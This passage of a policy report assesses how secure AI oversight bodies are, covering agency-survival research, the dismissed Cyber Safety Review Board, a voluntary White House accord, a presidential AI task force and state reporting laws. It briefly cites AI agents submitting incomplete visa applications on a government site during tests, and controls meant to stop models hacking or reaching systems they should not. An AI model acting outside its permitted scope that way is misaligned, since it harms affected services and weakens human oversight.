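e^(0.73 + 0.52 + 0.67) ≈ 6.8 times as high.

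This is only an illustration, since the centre is probably smaller than most agencies in the data. It survived under new names, but without its former output. Lewis's method would not count a new name as a death, so an agency can count as surviving after its government has stopped much of its work.

Congress has other ways to protect an agency from the president. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) examines five: creating the agency by statute, exempting it from the president's power to reorganise, letting it bypass the White House budget office, giving its leaders fixed terms, and requiring members from both parties. Agencies with any of these protections lasted longer, though the evidence for fixed terms was the weakest. Lewis estimated that a regulatory agency had a 48 per cent chance of surviving fifty years, compared with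 25 per cent for other agencies. Commissions without such protections did not last as long as agencies with a single head.

He offers two reasons. Protected agencies are harder to close, and their policies stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less cause to close them. He assumed the second because no measure of policy covers every agency. The data also end in 1997, and fixed terms may protect agencies less now than they did then. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, the model of an insulated agency, before their terms were over.

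An agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age. Downs argued in a 1967 book on bureaucracy that bureaus become safer as they get older. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) predicts that the risk starts low, climbs, and then falls for agencies that have built a good record. It assumes that politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare, visible failures, and that they wait for more evidence before closing one because closure is expensive and almost impossible to undo. The histories of 398 agencies, 227 of which closed, fit this pattern, although the paper's abstract puts the peak at five years and its conclusion puts it at twelve.

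They also found, contrary to the usual view, that agencies were safer when the government was running large deficits. Closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay, relocation and concessions to its defenders. Divided government also protected agencies, which is relevant from January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress.

On these figures, the AI bodies are approaching the age at which closure is most likely. The pattern comes from the United States and may not apply elsewhere, but British ministers behaved similarly towards executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. They tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, particularly those that drew a lot of press, and how well an agency met its targets made little difference. Press coverage might therefore put a public body at risk as well as help it. UK AISI is a counterexample so far, since the government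 gave it more money three months after the institute's own testing failure.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Lewis's data leave out advisory boards, which usually have the weakest legal basis. One such board was the closest thing the United States had to a public investigator of hacking incidents.

President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and it began work the following February. The department used its general power to appoint advisory committees. The board's members, about fifteen officials and private security experts, served alongside their ordinary jobs and relied on companies to cooperate. Even so, the board reported in April 2024 that a "cascade" of avoidable security failures at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers steal American officials' email. Microsoft promised changes.

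Late that year the board began investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, citing the "misuse of resources". The inquiry had begun about six weeks earlier, and the board had not yet published anything from it.

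The secretary dismissed the board's members, and his memo invited them to reapply. Biden's order stayed in force, so the board still existed on paper but had no members. Nobody had to repeal a law, hold a vote or explain why the inquiry should stop.

The memo covered every advisory committee in the department, so it is not evidence that anyone wanted to bury the Salt Typhoon findings. A statute might not have saved the review board. A week later Trump dismissed three members of the civil liberties board, which has a statute, and left it with too few members to do official business. But with a statute, Congress could at least have cited the law in objecting. In 2023 the Biden administration had asked Congress to write the review board into law and give it subpoena power, and Congress did not act.

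### The White House accord

The White House's main response to the events of mid-2026 has been an agreement with no statute behind it. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page with four layers of control:

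- internal controls that watch models during training and use, and stop them hacking or getting into systems they should not reach;
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The accord is voluntary. Its text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023.

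Officials met the signatories on 3 December and settled some dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The table's last row gives the deadline for a separate report by the president's new AI task force, counted from the day he announced it.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company has an internal team and an outside auditor, and has announced a process for its controls |
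| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for the controls are in place; board committees "aim" to have met |
| 1 February 2027 | The task force reports to the president |

All three dates fall about six months after the July incidents, so they give officials a reason to return to the subject then. But a company that misses a date faces no penalty, and the accord lets each company choose and pay its own auditor. The signatories' promise to "meet regularly to establish standards" also creates a legal risk. Crowell & Moring reports that private plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing the companies of coordinating to slow AI development.

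### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Hindustan Times names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, are members, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

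The group has 120 days to report on the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. According to press accounts of its charter, it will also consider whether the law should require AI developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards in their systems.

Clayton seems to want such a duty. On 17 October he called incident reporting a central priority and said that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He cited a new case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Neither SB 53 nor the new state laws modelled on it would clearly have required a report of this. A federal duty to disclose hacking and evasion could cover many of the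 near misses that the state laws leave out.

A temporary group of senior officials has advantages. Clayton and his colleagues can get an answer from any department within days, something the Commerce Department's testing centre could not do. A four-month deadline also leaves little time for interest to fade. The 9/11 Commission was temporary too, and its report quickly led to a law.

That commission, however, had a statute, subpoenas, its own staff and members who kept campaigning. The Force has no known budget, and its members also run large departments. Its report goes to Trump and his chief of staff, who can keep it private. If it recommends compulsory reporting, Congress will probably have to pass a law, and the Force will have finished its assigned task by then. House Democrat Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a durable strategy with congressional authorisation, and her party colleague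 Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would lead to concrete protections or was a public-relations exercise.

Ferguson's place in the leadership raises a question about independence, because his commission is investigating several of the companies that signed the accord and he now helps run a White House group that needs their cooperation. There is no sign that this has affected the investigation, which is confidential.

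### The AI bodies compared

The table sets out how secure each body is. It treats Cal OES only in its role under SB 53.

| Body | Legal basis | Money and staff | Power to compel | Duty to publish | Who could end or redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No statute; part of a ministry | About £66m a year, with £120m more announced in October 2026; over 100 technical staff | None | None | Ministers |
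| US testing centre | No statute; part of the Commerce Department | Up to $10m for 2026; under a third of UK AISI's staff | None | None | The commerce secretary or the president |
| AI Office | A Commission decision; its powers come from the AI Act | Part of the Commission's budget; about 125 staff, with 38 more promised | Documents, model evaluations, fines | None for incident reports | The Commission can reorganise it; the European Parliament and member states can change the Act |
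| Cal OES | SB 53 | No separate figure known | Only the reports that developers owe | Yearly summary from January 2027 | California's legislature and governor; Congress, by overriding state law |
| New York's new office | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No figure known | Reports within 72 hours, with penalties | Annual reports, according to the governor's office | New York's legislature and governor; Congress, by overriding state law |
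| California attorney general | State constitution | A large general law office | Subpoenas and lawsuits | Yearly summary of whistleblower reports; court filings are mostly public | Voters, every four years |
| Super Intelligence Force | A presidential announcement and charter | No known budget; officials with other jobs | None of its own | None | The president |

The bodies that can compel a company to act all get that power from a statute or a constitution. The two testing institutes, which know the most about how the models behave, have neither. Legal basis doesn't fully explain which bodies last, though, because UK AISI has prospered without a statute while the other institute has struggled. Money and political support have protected UK AISI so far, including through a change of government in 2024, but a minister with other priorities could withdraw both in a single budget.

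The California attorney general's office is the most secure of these bodies and the least specialised. Nobody can abolish it over AI, but it also has consumer fraud, civil rights and environmental cases to pursue, and a future attorney general could settle the OpenAI suit for little. Cal OES has a specific duty under SB 53 that recurs every year, but it can fulfil that duty with very little effort.

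### Putting the American centre into law

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the US testing centre in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill, by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the most that Congress allowed the centre for 2026. Obernolte called this "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and proposed $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he favoured more money too.

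An authorisation is only permission to spend. The appropriations committees decide each year how much an agency gets, and they can give it less than the authorised amount or nothing. Even at $20 million, the centre would have roughly a quarter of UK AISI's annual budget.

Lewis's results suggest that a statute would roughly halve the centre's risk of closure. It would do less about the White House's order to stop publishing, because establishing the centre in law would not by itself give it a right to publish. Congress could also require the centre to issue results by a fixed date each year, so that failing to publish would at least break the law. EPA recovered from the cuts of the early 1980s partly because its statutory duties had stayed in force.

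The bill also has little time, because it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Attempts to override state laws

Unlike the federal bodies, California's and New York's reporting systems rest on state law, which Congress can pre-empt, or displace, by passing a federal statute. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

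Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported a milder bipartisan attempt at pre-emption in June 2026, which Obernolte and Trahan combined with a statute for the testing centre and rules for the most advanced models. Supporters of pre-emption argue companies should not have to follow dozens of different laws on a technology that crosses state lines, and that the federal government is better placed to judge national security. A single federal reporting duty could also be stronger than the states' if it covered near misses.

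The danger is that Congress could displace the state duties before a federal agency is ready to receive reports, leaving developers with no duty to report to American officials in the meantime. In the 1970s, EPA's weaker limits on lead in petrol overrode bans that several cities had already passed. The California attorney general's lawsuit is less exposed to federal preemption than SB 53 because it relies on general business and nuisance law, though a broadly worded federal act might override that too.

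The November election has made broad pre-emption of state laws less likely. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's reworked bill would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states could go further. The bill would also add audit and disclosure rules for AI systems that help to build their successors. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gain full control of state government in six more states. This could lead to more laws like SB 53, and so to more pressure from companies for a single national rule.

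### Pressure on the AI Office

The AI Office's powers are harder to remove than those of any American federal body in the table. The European Commission proposed postponing the EU's rules on high-risk systems in November 2025, and the change took eight months of negotiation and parliamentary votes to become law. The Cyber Safety Review Board, by contrast, lost its members in a day. The AI Office's protection is still limited, because the postponement did pass, delaying one of the Act's two incident-reporting duties by at least sixteen months. The postponement did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on schedule.

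The US government also applies pressure in other ways, and did so before Trump's threat over the Google fine. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's technology laws, from entering the United States. The delay in testing Mythos showed that a European regulator can order an American company to hand over documents but may not get to examine a model if the American government restricts access to it.

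The office is also part of the Commission rather than an independent agency like a central bank. The commissioners who would decide on a fine for OpenAI or Anthropic are also responsible for trade relations with the United States. They may still act, as they did against Google. But if they slowed the AI cases to protect a trade deal, outsiders would struggle to prove it, because the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish studying the companies' replies.
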